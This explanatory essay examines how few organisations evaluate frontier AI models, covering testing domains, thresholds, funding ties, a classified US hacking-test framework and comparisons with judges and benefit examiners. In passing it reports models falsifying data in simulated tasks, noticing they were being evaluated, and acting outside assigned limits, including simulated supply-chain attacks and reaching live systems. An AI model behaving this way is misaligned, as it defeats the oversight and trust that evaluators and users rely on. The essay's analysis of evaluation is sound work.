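# Concentration of evaluation authority over AI capabilities in few hands

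## What an AI evaluator decides and how a review can go wrong

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that builds it (the developer) normally decides whether to release it, and first tests whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or do other large-scale harm. Leading developers also let a handful of private organisations and government institutes run tests. For people outside the company, these evaluators are often the only independent source on what an unreleased model can do. This gives them evaluation authority, meaning the formal or practical power to settle what others believe about a model's risk.

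When few organisations have the authority to evaluate AI capabilities, each one's habits and mistakes affect many decisions. How much this matters depends on what an evaluator decides, which is less than the word "authority" may suggest, and on how its judgement can go wrong.

### What the tests cover and how a review runs

Most of the testing falls into four domains. Biology and chemistry tests measure whether a model gives an attacker expertise that would otherwise have to come from a person. Cybersecurity tests measure whether it can find and exploit software flaws. Autonomy tests measure how much long, open-ended work it can do without people, above all AI research, since a model that automated AI research might bring on every other risk sooner. Deception tests check whether it falsifies results, conceals its actions or sabotages tasks. The developer reports the findings in a system card,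 the document it publishes with the model, and usually sorts them into levels. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and the lower High level in biology and chemistry, and stayed below High in AI self-improvement.

The British government's AI Security Institute published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The paper is still a useful guide to the order of steps in an evaluation. Staff begin with a risk model, an account of how a given capability would lead to actual harm, and pick tests relevant to it. They write down their methods, and even the form of the report, before they get the model, because the time between access and release is short. Testers learn little about what a model knows if it refuses to answer, so the institute asks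 for a version without the usual safety training, and for the ability to switch safeguards off and train the model further.

Testing happens in stages. Automated question sets take a few days. If they reveal something worrying, testers spend one or two weeks on manual work. Serious cases take several more weeks, in which specialists probe the model or researchers compare how people perform a task with and without it. At every stage, testers try to get the model's best performance by improving its prompts and tools. They score the answers by hand or with another model that follows a marking scheme, then compare the score with that of human experts. One virology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, has 322 laboratory troubleshooting questions and gives credit only for picking every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on it, and OpenAI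 reports that Astra scored 55.8%.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes how the result then feeds into a two-stage decision. The developer first asks whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A finding of danger therefore need not keep a model off the market. OpenAI, for example, released Astra at the Critical level, with stronger protections than before. An evaluator's objection is more likely to lead to an argument about safeguards than to a cancelled launch.

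### Who holds which power

An AI review involves four powers: choosing the tests, running them, interpreting the results and deciding on release. No single body holds all four, though people tend to speak of "independent evaluation" as though one did.

The choice of tests depends on what the developer wants from an outside assessor. In the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, an assessor who confirms the developer's work uses only the developer's methods, while one who checks its robustness chooses their own. An assessor may also just supply expertise or capacity that the developer lacks, and design tests for its internal use. The Forum adds that outside assessments complement internal processes rather than replace them.

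Developers also run most of the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, states that the company ran the majority of evaluations in-house. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran a small number of tests. Its main evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Apollo Research, which tests for deception, had three days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some evaluators do run substantial programmes of their own. The security firm Irregular put Astra through three suites of hacking tasks and published the results itself in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On the suite with the largest improvement, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for OpenAI's earlier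 model. But developers decide who can test a model before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release.

Interpretation is the power that developers and evaluators actually share, and most of an evaluator's influence probably comes from it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in a 2026 post that people keep conflating two different jobs, generating facts about a model and analysing what the evidence shows. He counts METR's and the British institute's capability tests as generating facts, and METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as analysis. The two are not always easy to separate. METR wrote that its Mythos 5.1 work did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in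 Anthropic's policies. It still concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and Anthropic cites METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment of low risk.

Small interpretive choices can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. On a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, well under OpenAI's threshold of 80%. Many of the misses were refusals, and when OpenAI counted those as correct to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90%. Readers can weigh such choices only if the report discloses them, and disclosure is uneven. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable reporting criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. *Audit Cards* (Staufer,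 Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for stating what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for stating what access and resources they had, and 0.15 for stating how they were selected and paid.

The developer normally decides whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. Anthropic writes that outside input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions, but it makes the determinations itself. Governments sometimes influence the decision. Ticong mentions that Anthropic restricted the earlier Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review. But an evaluator has no general veto. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute could not properly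 test the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so outsiders had to rely on the company's word that they worked.

An evaluator's authority is therefore mostly practical. A developer can overrule an evaluator, but it then has to explain itself to governments, customers and its own staff, who may have no evidence other than the evaluation. The developer may also learn from the evaluation, as Anthropic did when it changed its defences in response to the British institute's earlier findings.

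### Noise, thresholds and skill

However these powers are divided, someone has to judge a model's capabilities from test results, which are a poor guide. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmarks, the large automatically graded test sets the field relies on, can overestimate and underestimate progress at once. Astra's results show both problems. It got full marks on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that exposure to old flaws inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled. Other tests underestimated it. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but when OpenAI's own experts let the model work for many hours with up to 64 helper agents, it broke into a hardened browser and an operating system. Human grading doesn't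 solve the problem, because experts can disagree widely. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0 on a scale that runs to 4.

A simple model from signal detection theory describes how a review can go wrong. Each case is either dangerous or safe, but the reviewer sees only a noisy signal that tends to be higher for dangerous cases. The reviewer objects if the signal exceeds a threshold, which is how much evidence of danger they need before objecting. Skill is how well the reviewer tells dangerous cases from safe ones, whatever the threshold. The reviewer can make two errors, passing a dangerous case (a false clearance) or objecting to a safe one (a false alarm).

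Suppose the signal is a test score that averages 40 for safe models and 60 for dangerous ones, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 10. Two reviewers read the tests equally well, but the strict one objects to scores above 45 and the lenient one to scores above 55. If a model scores 50, the strict reviewer objects and the lenient one clears it. Neither has misread the result, since a safe model is exactly as likely to score 50 as a dangerous one.

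For a threshold *t*, the false alarm rate is 1 − Φ((*t* − 40)/10) and the false clearance rate is Φ((*t* − 60)/10), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given point. The strict reviewer raises a false alarm on 31% of safe models and clears 7% of dangerous ones. The lenient reviewer raises a false alarm on 7% of safe models and clears 31% of dangerous ones. If both see the same scores, they disagree about 24% of models. The table applies these rates to 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, and adds a more skilled reviewer whose signal has half the noise.

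| Reviewer | Objects above | Standard deviation of noise | False alarms (80 safe models) | False clearances (20 dangerous models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 45 | 10 | 25 | 1 |
| Lenient | 55 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| More skilled | 50 | 5 | 2 | 0 or 1 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only more skill reduces both. Counting mistakes treats a delayed product and a released weapon-maker's assistant as equally bad, so the lenient reviewer's lower total, about 12 against the strict reviewer's 26, is not enough to make it the better of the two. If *p* is the share of dangerous models, *a* the harm from a false alarm and *c* the harm from a false clearance, the threshold with the lowest expected harm in this example is 50 + 5 ln[(1 − *p*)*a* / (*pc*)]. With 20% of models dangerous, the strict threshold is right for someone who thinks a false clearance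 is about 11 times as bad as a false alarm, and the lenient one is right for someone who thinks it is about 1.5 times as bad. Better science can sharpen the signal and perhaps the estimate of *p*, but it cannot settle how bad each error is, which a reviewer judges, knowingly or not, by setting a threshold.

Thresholds do differ in this way. On SecureBio's virology test, Anthropic treats a score as notable once it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI uses 31%, roughly what the top fifth of experts achieved. A model scoring 27% would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference no longer matters on this test because today's models score far above both thresholds, and the choice of threshold matters mainly when scores are close to it. For some newer biology tests, OpenAI set provisional thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and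 it says that setting them is difficult.

Danger comes in degrees, and an evaluator often writes a hedged paragraph rather than simply objecting or not, so the model is a simplification. A reviewer's skill also depends partly on the conditions of the review. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in only 0.17% of runs of one simulated task, but warned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Apollo had so little time and partly because Astra so often remarked that it was being evaluated. A developer that grants three days instead of three weeks makes the signal noisier for any evaluator, however good.

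### Why courts, audits and inspections are useful comparisons

Nobody can yet estimate the thresholds and skill of AI evaluators from their record, because the record is too small. The records of judges, auditors and inspectors are more informative. They decide thousands of broadly similar cases with real discretion, and the files often show who handled each case and how it was assigned. Where a court assigns cases by lot, each judge's caseload should be about equally hard on average, so a large gap between two judges' decisions reflects the judges and not the cases. AI evaluation lacks nearly all of these features. Developers release a few frontier models a year, and evaluators mostly test different things, by arrangement. It also seldom becomes clear whether an evaluator was right. A company's collapse may expose a bad audit, but if a cleared model helps an attacker, investigators may never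 trace the help, and if safeguards block a capability, nobody learns what attackers would have done with it. Courts partly share this last problem, since a judge who jails a defendant never sees what the defendant would have done if released. But AI tests change much faster than the law. A judge may apply much the same law for a decade, whereas Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already passed the best human scores on many of them. An evaluator's good record may therefore come from tests that developers no longer use.

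## How few organisations evaluate frontier AI models

Developers run most of the evaluations they publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 from outsiders, or a little over two per system card. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

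The mapping covers only the links that evaluators and funders disclose. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors. Evaluation could be more or less concentrated than the mapping suggests, depending on whether these assessors are the usual few or organisations that nobody else uses. A count of evaluations also gives an afternoon's automated run the same weight as weeks of work by specialists, so the 68% is a poor guide to how much anyone learned from each side's tests.

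### Who tests what

Brundage and colleagues also give the fullest account of the outside evaluators. It is partly an insiders' account, since its authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research and relied on their own experience where they found no published source. Together with recent system cards, it suggests that each of the four main risk domains has one prominent private specialist, while the British and American government institutes work across several. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The table adds a fifth kind of work, testing a model's safeguards by attacking them.

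| Domain | Prominent private evaluators | Example of government testing |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | SecureBio | British and American institutes, on OpenAI's o1 |
| Cybersecurity | Irregular | British and American institutes, on OpenAI's o1 |
| Autonomy | METR | British and American institutes, on OpenAI's o1 |
| Deception and unsafe behaviour | Apollo Research | British institute, on GPT-6 Astra |
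| Resistance to attacks on safeguards | Gray Swan, FAR.AI, Haize Labs | British institute, on GPT-5.5 |

The private specialists tend to serve more than one leading developer. In cybersecurity, Irregular runs hacking tests for Anthropic and also concluded that offensive use of OpenAI's Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* describes three incidents, among 141,006 of Anthropic's cybersecurity test runs, in which Claude models got into the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left the test systems connected to the internet.

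METR has a similar position in autonomy evaluation. Besides its work on Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, it analysed OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex-Max and used private statements from OpenAI about its plans to estimate what the company's next models could do. SecureBio also influences evaluations it doesn't run, because OpenAI and Anthropic both use its virology test. Even an evaluation that a developer runs in-house can therefore depend on an outsider's judgement of what to ask and which answers are right.

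Attacking safeguards to test them is the least concentrated kind of evaluation. Gray Swan helped OpenAI test whether Astra follows malicious instructions planted in material it reads, and at least two other specialist firms do comparable testing. More firms have entered this area probably because outsiders can do much of the testing on the released product, without the special access needed to test an unreleased model.

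No domain is a pure monopoly, mainly because government institutes also test models. In 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, using the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, the hacking benchmark Cybench and METR's sets of autonomy tasks. More recently the British institute found that Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task, even when testers had made the limits explicit, according to a summary in Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. These actions included simulated attacks on a software supply chain. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements for CAISI to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so one American agency now deals with five large developers.

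All of these organisations are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. The British institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and CAISI has substantially less. Worldwide, organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety probably employ only a few hundred people full time. At an organisation of Apollo's size, the judgement of a handful of researchers may determine the accepted way of testing for deception.

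Membership lists can overstate how many organisations are able to evaluate frontier models. The AI Evaluator Forum, founded in December 2025 to agree on shared standards, has eight founding members, but several of them, such as the think tank RAND, do much besides testing frontier models. Ten governments and government bodies, including those of Australia and Kenya, belong to an international network that runs joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the network's three published exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. In an exercise on AI agents led by Singapore and Britain, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. There is no record that it ran a model, though it may have been able to. A member that writes questions for a test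 can't check the leader's result unless it can also rerun the test.

Several barriers keep the number of evaluators small. An evaluator of unreleased models needs a developer's permission, secure facilities and people with rare skills, whom the developers also want to hire. Elizabeth Barnes of METR writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limits METR's hiring to some degree, given how fast pay at AI companies is rising. Demand is also uncertain, because most developers take part voluntarily. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside organisations could not supply the most demanding audits if all developers asked for them tomorrow. Evaluators already prioritise the work where they expect the most risk or expect to learn the most. Coverage is thinnest outside the leading American companies, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested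 before its release.

### Concentration within a domain

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It takes each organisation's share of a market in per cent, squares it, and adds up the squares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and *n* organisations of equal size score 10,000/*n*. Because shares are squared, one large share raises the index more than several small shares with the same total. A market split 50–50 scores 5,000, and one split 80–20 scores 6,800. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

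Suppose four evaluators each do a quarter of all outside testing. The index for the whole field is 4 × 25² = 2,500, which is high but suggests that a reader could compare four opinions. If one of the four does all the biology testing, another all the hacking, another all the autonomy and another all the deception, the index for the whole field is still 2,500, but within each domain it is 10,000 because one evaluator does all the testing there.

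The domain figure matters more because evaluators in different domains can't replace each other. Antitrust economists similarly define a market by which other sellers a customer could turn to. A government that doubts SecureBio's finding on a model's knowledge of viruses can't get a second opinion from Apollo's results on deception, and Irregular's hacking tests won't reveal a way to misuse the model that SecureBio has overlooked. Developers also make decisions by domain, which is why OpenAI could give Astra different risk levels in cybersecurity and biology.

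The real field is less extreme than four monopolies because the government institutes cover several domains. The table therefore also includes a case in which one generalist does a quarter of the work in every domain and a specialist in each does the rest. All the domains are the same size.

| Arrangement | Index for the whole field | Index in each domain |
|---|---|---|
| Four evaluators, each doing a quarter of every domain | 2,500 | 2,500 |
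| Four specialists, each alone in one domain | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Four specialists and one generalist | 2,031 | 6,250 |

With the generalist, the whole field looks less concentrated than if four evaluators shared everything equally, but each domain is two and a half times as concentrated. System cards don't support an exact figure for the real field because some testers are unnamed and there is no obvious unit for measuring a share. The number of tests, the hours spent and the influence on the final decision would all give different answers.

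Even a single domain may be too broad a category for counting evaluators. The British institute's attempt to break GPT-5.5's safeguards and Irregular's measurement of Astra's hacking ability both belong to cybersecurity, but neither result could be used to correct the other because they concern different models and different questions. A particular claim about a particular model often has only one outside source, and sometimes none.

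A high index isn't bad in itself. If only twenty people in the world can design a good test for deception, they may do better work in one organisation than split into four groups of five, since such a test needs engineers, experimenters and people who know the models well. Merging evaluators might therefore raise skill, in the sense used earlier for reviewers. But it also leaves nobody outside the merged organisation well placed to notice when its skill is lower than people think.

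### Shared money, people and outlook

The index counts every organisation as separate, but two evaluators may not be fully independent if they rely on the same funder, hire from the same circle and share the same concerns. There is some evidence of all these ties in this field, and the evidence of shared funding is the strongest. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that funding for outside evaluation comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources that recur across evaluators, and that it is significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce.

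Random giving also produces some concentration, so the index has to be compared with chance. If 20 grants of equal size are each equally likely to come from any of 10 funders, a few funders will happen to make four or five grants and others none. Perfectly even funding would score 1,000 on the index, but the expected score with *k* funders and *n* grants is 10,000 × [1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)/*n*], which here is 1,450. A score of 1,450 would need no explanation beyond chance. The mapping found more concentration than its chance baseline, so some funders do recur for a reason. The reason may be innocent, for example that few other donors took an interest in the subject.

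AI assessment organisations are generally funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from frontier AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Barnes says METR is open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, but excludes senior decision-makers and keeps such donations below half of its funding. METR also gets free access to models for research and evaluations, and she counts both the donations and the access among its conflicting incentives. Epoch AI, a research group that builds and runs AI benchmarks, says on its *Support us* page that it aims to charge partners at least as much as industry consultants would, promises to disclose industry sponsorship, and keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

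Philanthropies also fund testing done for governments. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, paid for several of the benchmarks that the British and American institutes used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Founders Pledge, which directs entrepreneurs' donations, has funded evaluations of manipulation by AI that FAR.AI is developing for the European Union's AI Office, and gave $200,000 to another group, Apart Research, for similar work. Even a government institute that is independent of developers can therefore rely on tests that a private donor chose to fund.

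The links between people are harder to weigh. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an online commentary, objects that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. It estimates that Open Philanthropy recommends where about a third of AI safety funding goes, and points out that medical research has disclosure rules and review boards for such conflicts. The tie is real but two steps away from any evaluation, and the commentary doesn't show that it led anyone to soften a finding. More direct conflicts could arise when staff move between developers and evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for moves in both directions.

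Some critics think evaluators' shared outlook is a bigger problem than their funding. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum essay, places Apollo, METR and the British institute in one social cluster with common assumptions. It mainly criticises Apollo's published plan for having an effect, which assumes that regulation will require independent audits and action on worrying results. The essay objects that no such regulation exists, and that evaluators sometimes have an incentive to side with AI companies against creating it. The claim about regulation is now too strong, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to undergo independent evaluation, at least where they can find qualified assessors. But signing is voluntary, and the essay's point about incentives doesn't depend on there being no rules at all.

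Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators and developers share another interest, because a finding that a model is alarmingly capable also advertises the model. If this is right, an evaluator can please a developer without declaring its model safe. Developers can feature alarming findings in their system cards and give access to evaluators likely to produce them, and the more they do so, the more evaluators look like part of a publicity campaign.

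People who went into evaluation because they fear advanced AI may object on less evidence than others would, while people who need a developer's goodwill to test its next model may require more. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Either one would shift the thresholds of several evaluators together, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than if each had set its threshold independently.

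Public money could weaken some of these ties, and the British institute's budget shows that governments can fund evaluation on a scale donors rarely match. But government involvement also concentrates authority over evaluation in its own way, as a new American programme illustrates.

### The American testing framework of August 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to create a voluntary framework for testing how well frontier models can hack. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that they finished it at the start of August, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into the systems of real companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting in August agreed to the framework, and that smaller AI developers were unhappy with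 it.

Under the order, a small group of national security officials builds a benchmark for advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers for access to each covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order says it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so an unfavourable result can't by itself stop a release. The plan would also exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026).

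Both the benchmark and the threshold are classified, and officials share the threshold only with developers and researchers "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order did not classify the framework itself, but the White House decided to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). As of 10 September, it had not published them, CBS News (2026) reported.

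There is a decent case for keeping the test itself secret, because developers could train their models on a published hacking benchmark and the tasks might give attackers ideas. The case for keeping the programme's rules secret is weaker. If the rules are secret, a company can't tell in advance whether its model will be covered, and researchers can't tell whether two similar models were treated the same way.

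In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She calls this a concentration of authority with no outside validation, since no qualified outsider could catch an error. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't take money from the developers they would assess, but they have long-standing relationships with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. Liu counts these relationships as an advantage, and they would certainly speed up the assessments, but they make the centres less independent of the government than of developers.

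Whether the framework makes cybersecurity testing more or less concentrated depends on how others use its results. If they weigh the NSA's assessment alongside those of Irregular, CAISI and the British institute, the index for the domain falls. If customers and other agencies defer to the NSA's classified verdict, the domain could have more testers than before but only one whose opinion counts. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly to keep any single institution from holding too much power over AI oversight. Their approach requires a sizeable supply of private auditors, which does not exist yet.

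### The larger share that developers hold

The focus on outside evaluators may be misplaced, because if 68% of the cited evaluations are internal, the organisation with the most evaluation authority over a model is usually its own developer. Recruiting more outsiders does little to reduce concentration as long as the developer does two thirds of the work. Suppose the evaluations of one model split as the mapping found overall, with 68% by the developer and 32% by outsiders. The developer's share alone contributes 68² = 4,624 points to the index. The total would be 5,648 if a single outsider did all the rest, and still 4,656 if 32 outsiders did 1% each.

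Developers also hold information that outsiders can't replace. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' own evaluations with those of third parties on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Only the developer can report with authority on some subjects, including where training data came from and who moderated the content. The conference version (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) adds, based on interviews, that developers give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or a rule requires them. More outside evaluators would not fill that gap unless they could also see the company's records.

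Developers do most of the evaluation work, as the objection says, but that is weaker evidence about who holds authority, which depends on whom others believe. A developer has money at stake in a favourable result, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. A customer or government that discounts internal results for this reason must rely on the third of the work done outside, where each domain has only one or two evaluators. That outside work has also been more useful than its share suggests. The British and American institutes found safety problems before release that the developers had missed or left unfixed, and the developers then fixed them.

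A blind spot in an outside evaluator's methods can affect more than one company. Irregular and METR, for example, each work with both OpenAI and Anthropic. A blind spot in the methods of OpenAI's own testers mostly affects OpenAI, because they examine its models.

Outside evaluators can also have more influence than their share of the tests implies if they check the developer's work instead of adding to it. METR mostly did this kind of checking with Mythos 5.1. In an earlier case, it read the unredacted version of a safety document and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. A few people can cover a lot of internal testing this way, but they have to trust the developer to show them all of it.

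## How much a decision depends on who reviews the case

Having so few organisations evaluate frontier models matters more if competent evaluators would reach different verdicts on the same model. Fields with many reviewers give little reason to expect agreement. In courts and benefit offices, qualified people who apply the same rules to similar cases often decide very differently. Researchers can measure these differences wherever cases are assigned randomly or almost randomly.

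### Measuring a reviewer's leniency

If a court assigns cases by lot, a large gap between two judges' approval rates normally comes from the judges, not their cases. But chance can produce a large gap when caseloads are small. If a judge would grant a share *p* of applications in the long run, the standard deviation of their approval rate over *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a judge who grants 40%, that is about 15 percentage points over 10 cases, 5 points over 100 and 1.5 points over 1,000. Two judges with identical habits could easily end up 20 points apart after 10 cases each, but would be very unlikely to after 1,000.

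The usual measure of leniency is a leave-one-out average. For each case, researchers take the reviewer's average decision in all of that reviewer's other cases. If *D* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and the reviewer decided *n* cases, the leniency that applicant *i* faced is

*L*ᵢ = (total approvals − *D*ᵢ) / (*n* − 1)

An examiner's leniency is calculated for each applicant from the examiner's other cases, because including the applicant's own case would build the decision into the measure used to predict it. If an examiner approves three of five applications, the leniency is 2/4 = 0.5 for an approved applicant and 3/4 = 0.75 for a rejected one. The gap is large only because the caseload is tiny. With 251 cases, it would be 0.4 percentage points.

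Researchers then test whether a reviewer's leniency predicts the decision in the case they left out. They also check that leniency is unrelated to facts settled before cases were assigned, such as the applicant's age. If it is related to them, the cases probably weren't assigned at random.

### Asylum judges

American immigration courts decide whether people who say they fear persecution may stay in the country. Administrators in each court assign cases to even out the workload, regardless of how strong the claims are. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined about 140,000 decisions, most from the early 2000s, by 225 immigration judges. In Miami, a Colombian had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Half of Miami's judges granted asylum to Colombians at rates more than 50% above or below the court's average.

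A comparison of judges has to stay within one court, and preferably within one nationality of applicant. Chinese asylum applicants won 7% of their cases in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando, but different people settle in different cities, so some of that gap may reflect differences in their claims. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues knew of no reason why Orlando should attract so many more genuine refugees, so the gap is suspicious, but it is not a clean measure of the judges' influence.

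They also studied the asylum officers who hear many claims before a court does. In one regional office, grant rates for Indian applicants ranged from 3% to 88%. The office's average was 39%, and 15 of 39 officers differed from it by more than half of that average. Across applicants from all the main refugee-producing countries, only one in eleven officers in that office was so far from the average. An officer can therefore look ordinary overall but be very unusual on one kind of case. This measure can also miss unusually high grant rates where the average is already high. Another office had no such outliers on Ethiopian cases, but its average grant rate was 72%, and a rate 50% higher than that would exceed 100%.

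Judges in the same immigration court still differ widely in how often they grant asylum. TRAC, a research project that obtains and analyses government records, publishes figures for every judge with at least 100 asylum decisions. According to TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), denial rates among 50 San Francisco judges ranged from 1.3% to 91.6% over six years. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) gives grant rates from 4.8% to 97.1% in the same court, and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York.

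These ranges overstate how far apart two typical judges are, because they compare the highest and lowest denial rates in a large group. If judges' denial rates followed a bell curve, the expected gap between the highest and lowest would be about 2.3 standard deviations among 5 judges and 4.5 among 50. The number of judges doesn't fully explain the ranges, though. El Paso and Tucson each had five judges in TRAC's 2024 figures, but their ranges were 66 and 16 percentage points.

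Cases are not always assigned to judges as randomly as they seem to be. Thorley (2019), in *Essays on Courts, Randomization, and Experiments*, describes how ordinary procedure can undo random assignment: some judges are more likely than others to get a given case, cases change hands after the draw, and some drop out before anyone records a result. Some immigration judges also handle specialised dockets. These factors could explain a gap of a few points between judges, perhaps ten or twenty, but it is hard to see how they could explain a gap of ninety.

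A large gap between judges' grant rates doesn't show which judge is wrong. As Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out, a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be the fair one on a court where most judges are too harsh.

A reviewer's leniency can also change over time. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that 279 judges, about 38% of those employed in late 2024, have since resigned or lost their jobs. New appointments account for part of the rise in denials. But three quarters of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026 also denied a larger share at the end than at the start, by 33 percentage points on average. Changes in policy and in the claims may have contributed. A reviewer's six-year average can therefore hide a large change, and many reviewers can change in the same direction at once.

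### How many outcomes the reviewer changes

Disability benefit decisions offer a better estimate of how many people would have had a different result with another reviewer, which the gap between two extreme judges doesn't show. The US Social Security system pays people whose health prevents substantial work, and state offices make the first decision. In most offices, a computer assigns each new application to the next available examiner. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, analysed 2.2 million applications that about 8,700 examiners decided in 2005 and 2006.

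Examiners' approval rates ranged from 17% at the 1st percentile to 64% at the 99th, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With about 250 cases per examiner, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. Part of the remaining variation arises because examiners work in different offices and sometimes specialise, for instance in one type of illness. Adjusting for such differences reduces the standard deviation to 6 points, still about twice what chance would produce.

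Being assigned an examiner whose approval rate is 10 percentage points higher raises an applicant's chance of eventually getting benefits by only 2.3 points. The effect is small because applicants can appeal or reapply, and about three quarters of those who appeal a refusal end up with benefits. Maestas and colleagues extend this relationship to the whole range of possible approval rates to sort applicants into three groups. About 57% would get benefits whoever first handled their case, and 20% would never get them. For the remaining 23%, the result depends on the examiner, compared with 60% before appeals.

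The 23% includes every applicant for whom even one very unusual examiner would have changed the result. Without the most extreme 1% of examiners at either end, the figure falls to just under 11%. In practice, most applicants get an examiner close to the average. If the average examiner in each office had decided every case, only about 2% of outcomes would have been different, because the typical examiner's approval rate is just 8 percentage points from the average and 0.23 × 8 is about 2.

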